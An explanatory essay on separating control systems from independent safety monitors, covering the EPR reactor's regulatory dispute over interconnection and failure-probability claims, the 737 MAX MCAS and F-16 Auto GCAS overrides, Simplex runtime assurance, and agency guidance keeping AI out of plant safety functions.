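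The control system thus acts, and the protection system monitors it and has the authority to stop it. In 2008 and 2009, regulators in Finland, Britain and France objected that the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) had far too many connections between the two systems. Areva, the French company that designed the reactor, and EDF, the French utility that wanted to build it in Britain, had to change the design. The dispute was about how separate a monitor has to be and how to show that it is separate enough.

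### Sharing parts between control and protection

In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs systematically for common-cause failures, according to its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued design criteria that remain in the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. Criterion 24 requires designers to separate a reactor's protection system from its control systems. If a control component fails, or if a part shared by both systems fails or is out for repair, what is left must still meet every requirement for a protection system. Designers must also limit the connections between the two systems "so as to assure that safety is not significantly impaired".

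Criterion 24 therefore allows the control and protection systems to share some equipment. Suppose the control system takes its pressure reading from one of the protection system's four sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low value, the control system will raise the pressure unnecessarily. The same fault then creates the danger and disables one of the four sensors meant to detect it. The other three must be able to detect the danger even if one of them has also failed.

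This is one reason for having four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and shutting down when any two agree, as the EPR does. If two channels are out of action, the other two can still stop the reactor. Requiring two to agree also prevents a single faulty channel from shutting down the plant needlessly. If each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and the misses are unrelated, the system misses it about once in 250,000 times. If each also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm during some period, the chance of a needless shutdown is about one in 1,700, compared with one in 25 if any single channel could trigger a shutdown.

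Voting works well against a broken sensor or a loose wire, but it doesn't protect against a programming mistake in software that all four channels run. That weakness became central to the argument over the EPR, which relied on computers for nearly everything.

### Grading the functions and the equipment

Building a whole power station to the standard of its protection system would be extremely expensive, so designers grade both functions and equipment. Under the international standard IEC 61226, category A covers the functions that matter most to safety, such as shutting down the reactor. Category B covers functions that support those in category A or make them less likely to be needed, and category C covers those with a smaller or less direct part in safety. Equipment has a matching class from 1 to 3, and class 1 equipment must meet the strictest rules for design and testing.

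The grades determine how much evidence a designer must supply, not how much human approval a system needs. The protection system can take the most drastic action in the plant without human approval, and designers must supply the most evidence for it.

The EPR's grades became part of the dispute in Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulated nuclear safety at the time. HSE's letter to the two companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (16 April 2009), has an annex in which HSE's experts listed the companies' categories beside their own. The table shows the main systems, with the French categories translated into the international ones. A platform is the family of hardware and basic software on which engineers build a particular system.

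| System | Main job | Platform | Companies' category | HSE's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection System | Shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling | Teleperm XS | A | A |
| Safety Automation System | Manages the plant after an accident; backup shutdown | SPPA-T2000 | B | A |
| Reactor Control, Surveillance and Limitation System | Controls the reactor core | Teleperm XS | C | B |
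| Process Automation System | Controls other plant equipment | SPPA-T2000 | C | B or C |
| Process Information and Control System | Operators' main screens and controls | SPPA-T2000 | C | B |
| Safety Information and Control System | Operators' backup panel | Mostly hardwired | B | A |

HSE agreed with the companies about the Protection System but thought that most of the other systems belonged one category higher. They disagreed in particular about the operators' main screens. The companies thought category C was enough because operators could switch to the better-qualified backup panel if the screens failed. HSE thought that equipment good enough for the job should be used from the start, not just as a backup.

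### The objections in the British letter

HSE was examining the EPR under a British procedure for approving reactor designs before construction starts. The regulator warned that the problems could prevent approval. It judged that the arrangement of computers "appears overly complex", with two platforms that the same company had originally developed and a great many links between them.

Some of those links let lower-class systems write to higher-class ones, which HSE had "serious reservations" about. The EPR did this with signals called permissives, which indicate to the protection system whether a safety function applies in the plant's present state. Permissives are needed because some limits that make sense at full power would prevent operators from starting the reactor. HSE also asked about vetoes and resets. If a class 3 computer sent one of these signals by mistake, it could switch off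 a working protection system when the plant needed it. The usual British practice is one-way communication, in which the safety system sends data to lower-class systems and receives none from them.

A different worry was that the system controlling the reactor core and the system guarding against its errors both ran on the same platform, Teleperm XS. A hidden fault in the platform could in principle make the control system drive the reactor towards a limit and then prevent the shutdown that should follow. HSE told the companies to explain why this was not a concern.

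The regulator also found no class 1 displays or manual controls in the main control room or in the remote station, where operators can shut down the plant if they have to leave the control room. Sizewell B, the newest British reactor, had both, including a hardwired switch for stopping the reactor. In the EPR, a manual shutdown command appeared to go through a class 3 computer system, so operators who distrusted the plant's best computers would have had to override them through inferior ones.

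HSE hired a contractor to review the design in more detail, and the contractor reached much the same conclusions. *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, HSE's report on this stage, includes the contractor's point that the companies had distributed the safety functions over several levels of defence, as good practice requires, but had built all the levels on two platforms. One fault in a platform could therefore disable more than one level at once.

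### One failure in a billion

The companies' safety case depended on both platforms being extremely reliable. They claimed that the Teleperm XS protection system would fail once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it (10⁻⁵), and that the SPPA-T2000 backup would fail once in every 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

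HSE compared this with Sizewell B, where, for the most frequent faults, the claimed probability of failure was 10⁻⁴ for the computerised protection system alone and 10⁻⁷ with its backup. The backup, which was class 1 equipment with logic that did not use a computer, was therefore credited with reducing failures by a factor of 1,000. The EPR's designers wanted a factor of 10,000 from a backup that was itself a computer system, of class 2 or 3. As far as HSE knew, its makers had not developed it to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

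HSE thought even the separate claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards and guidance put the limit for a computer-based system at 10⁻⁴, but the companies claimed 10⁻⁵ for one platform and 10⁻⁴ for the other. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless trials, so demonstrating 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000, and testing the joint claim of 10⁻⁹ directly would take about three billion. Nobody can run that many trials, so the joint claim depended on assuming that the two platforms' failures were unrelated.

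The companies could not simply use more modest figures. When they tried more credible values in a sensitivity study, the estimated risk from the plant came close to the limits in HSE's safety principles or exceeded them. The tiny joint probability also made the loss of both platforms so improbable on paper that designers could effectively ignore it, as the regulator explained in a statement that Nuclear Engineering International printed.

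Knight and Leveson had tested the assumption that separately written programs have unrelated failures, and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random inputs.

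Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same difficult inputs.

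The tenfold excess among student programs can't be carried over to a reactor, because the EPR's platforms differed in hardware as well as software and professional engineers tested them far more thoroughly. But the experiment showed that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities, and even a small overlap would make the companies' figure far too low. If only one in 100 Teleperm XS failures had a cause that also disabled SPPA-T2000, both would fail about once in ten million demands, 100 times as often as the companies claimed. Defending the 10⁻⁹ figure requires showing that the overlap is much smaller than one in 100, and there is no obvious way to do that.

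### How the companies changed the design

On 2 November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators publicly explained that when a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, "they should not fail together". In the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), published by the French regulator, ASN, they wrote that the EPR as originally proposed did not comply with this principle because of the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems.

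Areva responded that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009). This was partly fair, since the regulators had not shown that control and protection would fail together. But the burden of proof lay with the companies. The claimed failure rates were so low that a plant could run for its whole life without revealing whether they were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

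By then the companies had promised HSE most of what it wanted. They had agreed to allow only one-way communication from the Protection System to lower-class systems, to justify any exception individually, and to provide class 1 displays and manual controls. They had also agreed to add a third safety system that did not use computers, and to claim less for the two that did. The table compares the claims before and after.

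| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | – | 10⁻³ |
| All together, if failures are unrelated | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The overall figure is the same, but the revised claims are much easier to support. The most demanding one needs about 30,000 flawless trials instead of 300,000, and the least demanding needs about 300.

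The result is also much less sensitive to a fault that the two platforms share. In the worst case, SPPA-T2000 would fail every time Teleperm XS does. The original design would then lose all automatic protection once in 100,000 demands, even if the companies' figure for Teleperm XS was right. In the revised design, the non-computerised backup would also have to fail, so the rate would be once in 10 million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). Sizewell B's pair has the same figure, but the comparison holds only for the functions that the backup can perform.

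EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for the revised design, describes a hardwired backup system that can shut down the reactor, start some of the emergency equipment and let operators keep the plant in a safe condition until the computers are working again. The report requires that no fault in the computerised systems can prevent the backup from operating. It gives the backup's purpose as "not to provide diversity per se" but to reach the necessary reliability in combination with the computers.

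HSE closed the issue in November 2010, about 19 months after its letter, with a few actions outstanding. Vincent de Rivaz, the head of EDF's British company, said the subject had been "vital to resolve". Under the final agreement, devices called one-way diodes on the network links let data out of the class 1 systems but not back in. The companies moved the permissives to class 1 equipment and raised the reactor control system to class 2.

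In 2012 the control system and the Protection System both still ran on Teleperm XS, so a fault in that platform could affect both. The companies had added a way to survive such a fault but had not removed its cause. The non-computerised backup also depends on instrument equipment elsewhere in the plant for its readings, and a fault there could make them wrong. Complete separation would require separate sensors for everything, which would mean more holes in the pipework and more equipment to maintain.

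Separation was expensive because the companies had to design a third safety system, install it in each of the plant's four divisions and keep it from causing needless shutdowns. One-way links keep faults out of the protection system, but they also keep out information that might be useful to it. Timing also mattered, because British approval comes before construction and the changes there were to a design on paper, while construction in Finland and France was already well advanced.

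The three countries chose different solutions. The Finnish plant was to have an analogue backup. In France, ASN ordered EDF to duplicate some protection functions from SPPA-T2000 on the higher-class Teleperm XS platform. This relies more on the better-qualified computers than the British solution, which relies more on equipment that isn't computer-based. Both are reasonable. A well-made system fails less often, but the French measure alone would do little if Teleperm XS had an undiscovered fault.

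### Why the reactor does not ask permission to shut down

Criterion 20 of the American rules requires the protection system to start the necessary systems automatically, mainly because people often have too little time to act. The EPR's non-computerised backup is designed for operators to intervene only after 30 minutes. Until then, the automatic functions have to work without them while people determine what has happened and whether their instruments are reading correctly.

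Operators can also shut down the reactor themselves, and HSE insisted on class 1 manual controls to preserve that power. The automatic system and the crew can each stop the plant independently. The permissives and vetoes worried the regulator so much because they could block a shutdown.

An EPR generates about 1,600 megawatts, so at £50 per megawatt-hour a needless shutdown costs roughly £1.9 million a day in lost output. It also carries some risk because it makes demands on the cooling systems.

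Designers face the same tradeoff when they decide what should happen if the protection system itself breaks. Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe state, or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or is exposed to conditions such as fire or flooding. The simplest way is to require current to keep the reactor running, so that a power cut shuts it down. The EPR's backup only partly follows this approach. Inside the backup, loss of a signal counts as a vote to shut down, but the final command to the circuit breakers needs power. Losing power to the backup therefore doesn't shut down a plant that is running normally, and the designers gave the backup an uninterruptible power supply so that it could still act when needed.

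### Less separation for smaller reactors

How much separation a plant needs also depends on how much harm it could do. NRC staff have written guidance for research reactors, medical isotope plants and other facilities that don't generate power. They start from the principle that most of these can pose "acceptably small or insignificant risk to the public" without any separation between the protection system and other subsystems. Some, such as high-power test reactors, may still need it.

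The guidance also relaxes the requirement for automatic action in small facilities, where the protection system may either act by itself or give the operator a clear warning. A power reactor's protection system must act by itself. The protection system therefore has more authority to shut down the reactor where an accident would be worse, which is the reverse of graduated autonomy in its plain form. A small reactor should still be able to shut down safely after any single failure, and should go to a safe state if the power fails.

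American regulators may soon extend this kind of grading to power reactors. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules to suit both new and existing designs (NRC, 2026). Applicants could depart from the general design criteria by justifying the change in their application, without asking for a formal exemption. These criteria include Criterion 24, so a designer could presumably argue for closer links between control and protection. The plant would still need adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

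The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, broadly support the idea. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), they agree that small and advanced reactors present different risks from large ones, but warn that removing detailed requirements could unintentionally introduce new weaknesses. They add that in some very small reactors, a surge in the chain reaction without a shutdown could do much more damage than a loss of cooling. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how good the protection system has to be. The change was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reform finalised under the same presidential order.

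The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting a newer engineering standard that would explicitly require designers to address any common cause of failure that could defeat a safety function. The version now in US regulations has no such clause. But the NRC does not require a backup built from different technology. Since 2022 its policy has let applicants use other methods, including arguments that a shared failure is very unlikely or would do little harm. The EPR's original figures give regulators reason to scrutinize claims that a shared failure is very unlikely.

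### AI in industrial control

Engineers developed these rules for programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. AI models are harder to predict and test, and companies have begun to use them around industrial equipment, for example to forecast when a pump will need repair. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes in places such as power stations, waterworks and factories.

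The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established method would do instead of AI. They want people to remain responsible for safety, and plants to be able to keep operating safely if the AI fails. They are firmest about large language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. This advice leaves room for AI in planning, maintenance and perhaps some control, but not in the part of the plant that corresponds to the EPR's Protection System.

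Their advice on connections is close to what HSE wanted. They prefer that the plant send out the data the AI needs without giving the AI a permanent way back in. Owners are free to ignore this guidance, whereas a reactor that breaks Criterion 24 needs an exemption. A one-way link also can't stop an AI's recommendation from reaching the plant through an operator who carries it out. In the icing experiment, errors in the command display likewise reached the aircraft through the pilots who followed it.

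## Two aircraft systems that override the pilot: the 737 MAX and the F-16

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move the aircraft's tail to push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. A wrong sensor reading could trigger this without any action by the pilots. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, and 346 people died.

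The F-16 fighter also has a system that takes control from the pilot, to pull the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots. Both systems act without anyone's agreement when lives are at stake, so the amount of authority alone can't explain why their records are so different.

### A function meant to change the feel of the controls

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if that angle gets too high, so American rules require the control column to resist as a pilot pulls towards a stall. The FAA (2020) explains in its review that the new engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow.

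MCAS restored the resistance by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose by using the column to move the elevator, a hinged surface on the back of the stabilizer. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer with electric switches, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, it overpowers the elevator, and pulling the column all the way back won't raise the nose.

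Boeing also had a commercial reason for MCAS. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), notes that Boeing needed the MAX to handle like the previous model so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

### How its authority outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct that. The stabilizer has to move further in slower air to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

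The safety assessment did not keep up with changes to MCAS. After the crashes, the FAA asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) compares the assessment with successive versions of the MCAS requirements. Boeing analysed failures for Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The Indonesian investigators similarly concluded that the new limit allowed "a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than the original assessment specified, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*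 (2019).

Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed extension did not need a new assessment. This was defensible for a single activation, since a large movement at low speed has about the same effect as a small one at high speed. But MCAS could activate repeatedly. Whenever a pilot used the trim switches and let go, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, it moved the tail again from its current position. Each movement was limited, but the total was not. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement.

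Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It based the rating partly on simulator tests in which the tail moved 0.6 degrees, never 2.5, and nobody simulated a faulty sensor. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses, one of which examines what happens when each component fails. KNKT thinks this analysis could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor.

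Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in less usual flying conditions, so the chance of one happening in those conditions had to be below one in ten million. Boeing calculated this by multiplying the chance of an MCAS failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance of being in those conditions. The chance of MCAS itself failing therefore had to be below about one in 10,000. The reviewers thought Boeing had misused the one-in-1,000 figure, which was meant for choosing flight tests.

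The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The approval process concentrated on parts that had changed from the previous model or were affected by a change. The sensors were the same as before, so they received little attention, even though a sensor fault could now move the tail. Boeing's analysis of combined failures had already rated it catastrophic to lose one angle sensor while the other gave false readings. Boeing treated this as the worst case and, after adding MCAS, did not reassess the apparently milder case of one wrong sensor.

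Boeing described MCAS as a handling aid, but the review team could not rule out that it was in effect a stall protection system. The distinction matters because accepted guidance does not allow a single failure to trigger a stall protection system by mistake.

The people checking the design were not very independent of the people producing it. The FAA has long delegated much of its approval work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing this work, and could not establish that Boeing had a safety group independent of its design teams. Its members believed that greater FAA involvement would probably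 have led to a safer design.

### Four seconds for the pilots to respond

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false MCAS activation. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow one second to recognise a fault and often three more before responding. Manufacturers had come to assume that airline pilots would respond within the same four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. A full movement of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.

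The reviewers found no study supporting the four-second figure. They cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they were expecting. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot may be talking to air traffic control when several alarms go off.

Boeing also made MCAS harder to recognise by removing its description from the draft flight crew manual in early 2016, around the time it added the low-speed values. Pilots did have a procedure for a stabilizer that moved by itself, which included switching off its electric motor. If they used it in time, they did not need to know what MCAS was. But it was one of several procedures that might fit what they were seeing, and a false angle reading also set off warnings that pointed to other problems.

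### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. Someone had miscalibrated the replacement during an earlier repair, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing and American investigators later showed that the standard installation test should detect such an error. KNKT could not confirm that the engineer had done the test properly, and the photographs he supplied as evidence were of a different aircraft.

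That evening, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and stayed on for about 96 minutes. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then noticed the aircraft descending. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he reconnected it, the movements came back, so he disconnected it again and turned the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. It had taken the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening. The captain reported faulty speed and altitude readings but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

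The next morning's crew, on flight 610, felt the stick shaker and saw a warning that their airspeed readings disagreed. An alert that the angle sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this one didn't have.

When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But this did not stop MCAS, and the stabilizer moved for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation, he trimmed after eight seconds. He then kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose up each time, which also reset MCAS. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 of these cycles.

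A pilot in this position has to fully reverse each movement. If MCAS moves the tail by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by only two, five rounds leave it another 2.5 degrees out of position. The first officer was looking for a checklist that fitted, and the captain did not tell him how much trim he was applying. When the captain handed over control near the end, the first officer trimmed too little. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, against the 75 pounds the rules allow for short periods with both hands, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

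According to KNKT, the crew could have recovered by no longer using the trim switches, so that MCAS stopped resetting, by trimming fully after every activation, or by cutting off the trim motor. Trimming in short bursts, a natural reaction to a heavy column, was dangerous. The investigators also criticised Lion Air's maintenance and how the two pilots worked together. These criticisms are fair, but a design for thousands of airline crews has to allow for some of them performing poorly on a given day.

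### Ethiopian 302

The FAA concluded from the safe landing in Jakarta that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem and deal with it using existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for this, especially as the Jakarta crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and still needed almost four minutes. On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to recognise a false nose-down movement and switch off the motor. It regarded the directive as a temporary measure while Boeing worked on the software.

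Four months later, the left angle sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left sensor showed about 75 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The stick shaker came on, and once the crew had raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for about nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only part of the way, and MCAS activated again. This crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer was far out of position.

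With the motor off, pilots have to turn the stabilizer with the hand wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position. Flight 302 was going very fast, and the crew could not move the wheel. Near the end of the flight, someone used the electric trim again, which required the motor to be back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

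The cutout switches therefore removed the cause of the problem, but they also turned off the motor, which was the easiest way to correct the trim. Crews needed to trim the aircraft back before switching off the motor. The reviewers later asked the FAA to make this order clearer in the procedure. They also noted that Boeing had expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer on flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX.

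### How Boeing repaired MCAS

The repaired MCAS compares the two angle sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight, so an error of 21 degrees like Lion Air's would disable it. With only two sensors, the software can't identify which one is wrong, so it can't outvote a faulty sensor and keep working, as a reactor's four protection channels can. MCAS can safely switch off instead because the aircraft flies adequately without it.

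MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past its threshold. The angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. MCAS also shuts off if the stabilizer moves too far from its position at the first activation. This limit is low enough that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

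MCAS still relies on a single angle sensor if the aircraft's computers detect an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS could make only one movement of at most 2.5 degrees. This is much safer than the original arrangement because the limit no longer depends on how well the pilots respond.

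Boeing also had each of the two flight control computers check the other's stabilizer commands. If the commands differ from its own calculation for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over. Both computers use the same input data for this check, so it can detect a faulty chip but not a faulty sensor, which the sensor comparison has to detect.

The FAA added a requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing still revised or added eight procedures and made the angle alert standard, and American airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review and cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarises the European regulators' own extended design review.

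### The F-16's last-second recovery

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes of this general kind and estimates that the system could prevent 98% of them. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, but the laboratory developed the system, so the estimate may be generous.

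The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began almost immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As long as that path clears the ground, the pilot notices nothing. When waiting any longer would leave too little room, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

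A fixed minimum altitude would not work nearly as well, because the height needed to recover depends on the speed and angle of the dive. An F-16 flying at 250 metres per second and pulling up at five times gravity loses about 450 metres from a 45-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost while rolling upright. An alarm set at 750 metres would go off constantly during low flying, and one set at 450 metres would be too late for the steeper dive.

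The engineers had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it ranks below not impeding the pilot because pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, states the second priority as a rule that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

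Waiting until the last moment also makes each activation more likely to be right. Five seconds before the aircraft has to pull up, most pilots in a steep dive are in control and about to pull up themselves. With a fraction of a second left, nearly all of them would have started, so a pilot who hasn't is probably in trouble. But waiting leaves little margin for an error in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position.

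The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014, and within four months the system had saved two pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the first rescue, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Popular Science reports two cases over a Nevada range in which pilots had lost consciousness. The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a similar rescue of a pilot in training from an allied air force, who later met the squadron that had flight-tested the system.

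Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved vary by date and by which aircraft they include. The research laboratory gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22 fighters, which have their own version of the system, for a total of 15 aircraft. Someone has to judge whether each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but this is fairly easy when the pilot was unconscious and heading for the ground.

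The system can't help if the aircraft is too slow or too badly damaged to fly the recovery. It also can't avoid other aircraft, or a mast missing from its map. The Air Force has been developing a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions and plans to combine the two. Defence Blog notes that pilots don't have to do anything to be protected, but can override the system. The F-35 has had a version since 2019, and engineers were still expanding and upgrading the F-16's in April 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026).

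### Switching while the backup can still work

Auto GCAS is an example of a general design called runtime assurance, whose best-known form is the Simplex architecture. In this architecture, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a main controller does the job, and a simpler backup controller can always bring the machine to safety. A monitor watches for danger, and a switch selects which controller's commands to carry out. The main controller may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. Engineers do have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, which is practical because these parts are simple.

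Runtime assurance is useful when the main controller is too complicated to check. Engineers can't test a neural network in every situation an aircraft might meet, but they don't need to if the backup is sound and takes over in time.

Taking over in time means switching while the backup can still reach safety, and a monitor that waits for visible danger may wait too long. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. If *C* is the set of states that count as safe, then at each step

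command sent = main controller's command, if the predicted next state is in *C*; otherwise, the backup's command.

The guarantee holds only if *C* contains only states from which the backup can avoid harm, and the backup keeps the machine inside *C*. A machine that starts in *C* then never leaves it, because each step either leads to another state in *C* or hands control to the backup, which keeps it there. Engineers can work out the boundary of *C* beforehand, or have the computer simulate the backup from the predicted state at every step and check that it succeeds, as Auto GCAS does.

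A car driving straight towards a wall shows how this works. If its speed is *v* and its brakes slow it at a constant rate *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The backup is full braking, so with the wall at distance *d*, the car is in *C* when

*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks every half second. The main controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second. After half a second, the car would be going 21 metres per second with 49.75 metres left. It would need 21² ÷ 10 = 44.1 metres to stop, so the switch lets the command through.

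Half a second later, the main controller commands another acceleration. That would take the car to 22 metres per second with 39 metres left, and it would then need 48.4 metres to stop. The switch therefore rejects the command and brakes at once, with 49.75 metres left, and the car stops 5.65 metres from the wall. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next half second would have allowed the second acceleration, because 39 metres would still have been clear at the end of it. The car would then have hit the wall at nearly 10 metres per second, even with full braking from that point.

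The guarantee also depends on the numbers being right. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, a car that starts braking at 49.75 metres hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. A designer can allow for wet roads by always using the lower figure. At 20 metres per second, the car then has to brake when the wall is about 67 metres away instead of 40, and on a dry road many of those stops will be unnecessary.

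Some designs make the smallest change to the main controller's command that keeps the machine safe, which is less abrupt than switching completely to the backup controller. Another approach stores the most recent path known to be safe, so that the machine can always fall back on it. Engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance, because the computer checks each path before relying on it.

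### Learned controllers and needless interventions

Engineers increasingly use runtime assurance with controllers trained on data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles and similar machines, explains that running several copies of a learned component offers limited protection because they tend to fail together. Simplex instead pairs the learned component with one that works differently, such as a simple braking rule.

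But even a perfect braking rule depends on accurate information about where obstacles are. If a learned vision system misses an obstacle, a monitor that relies on the same system will miss it too. A shared sensor creates the same weakness in a reactor. This weakness has led researchers to apply the Simplex idea to perception as well as to steering and braking.

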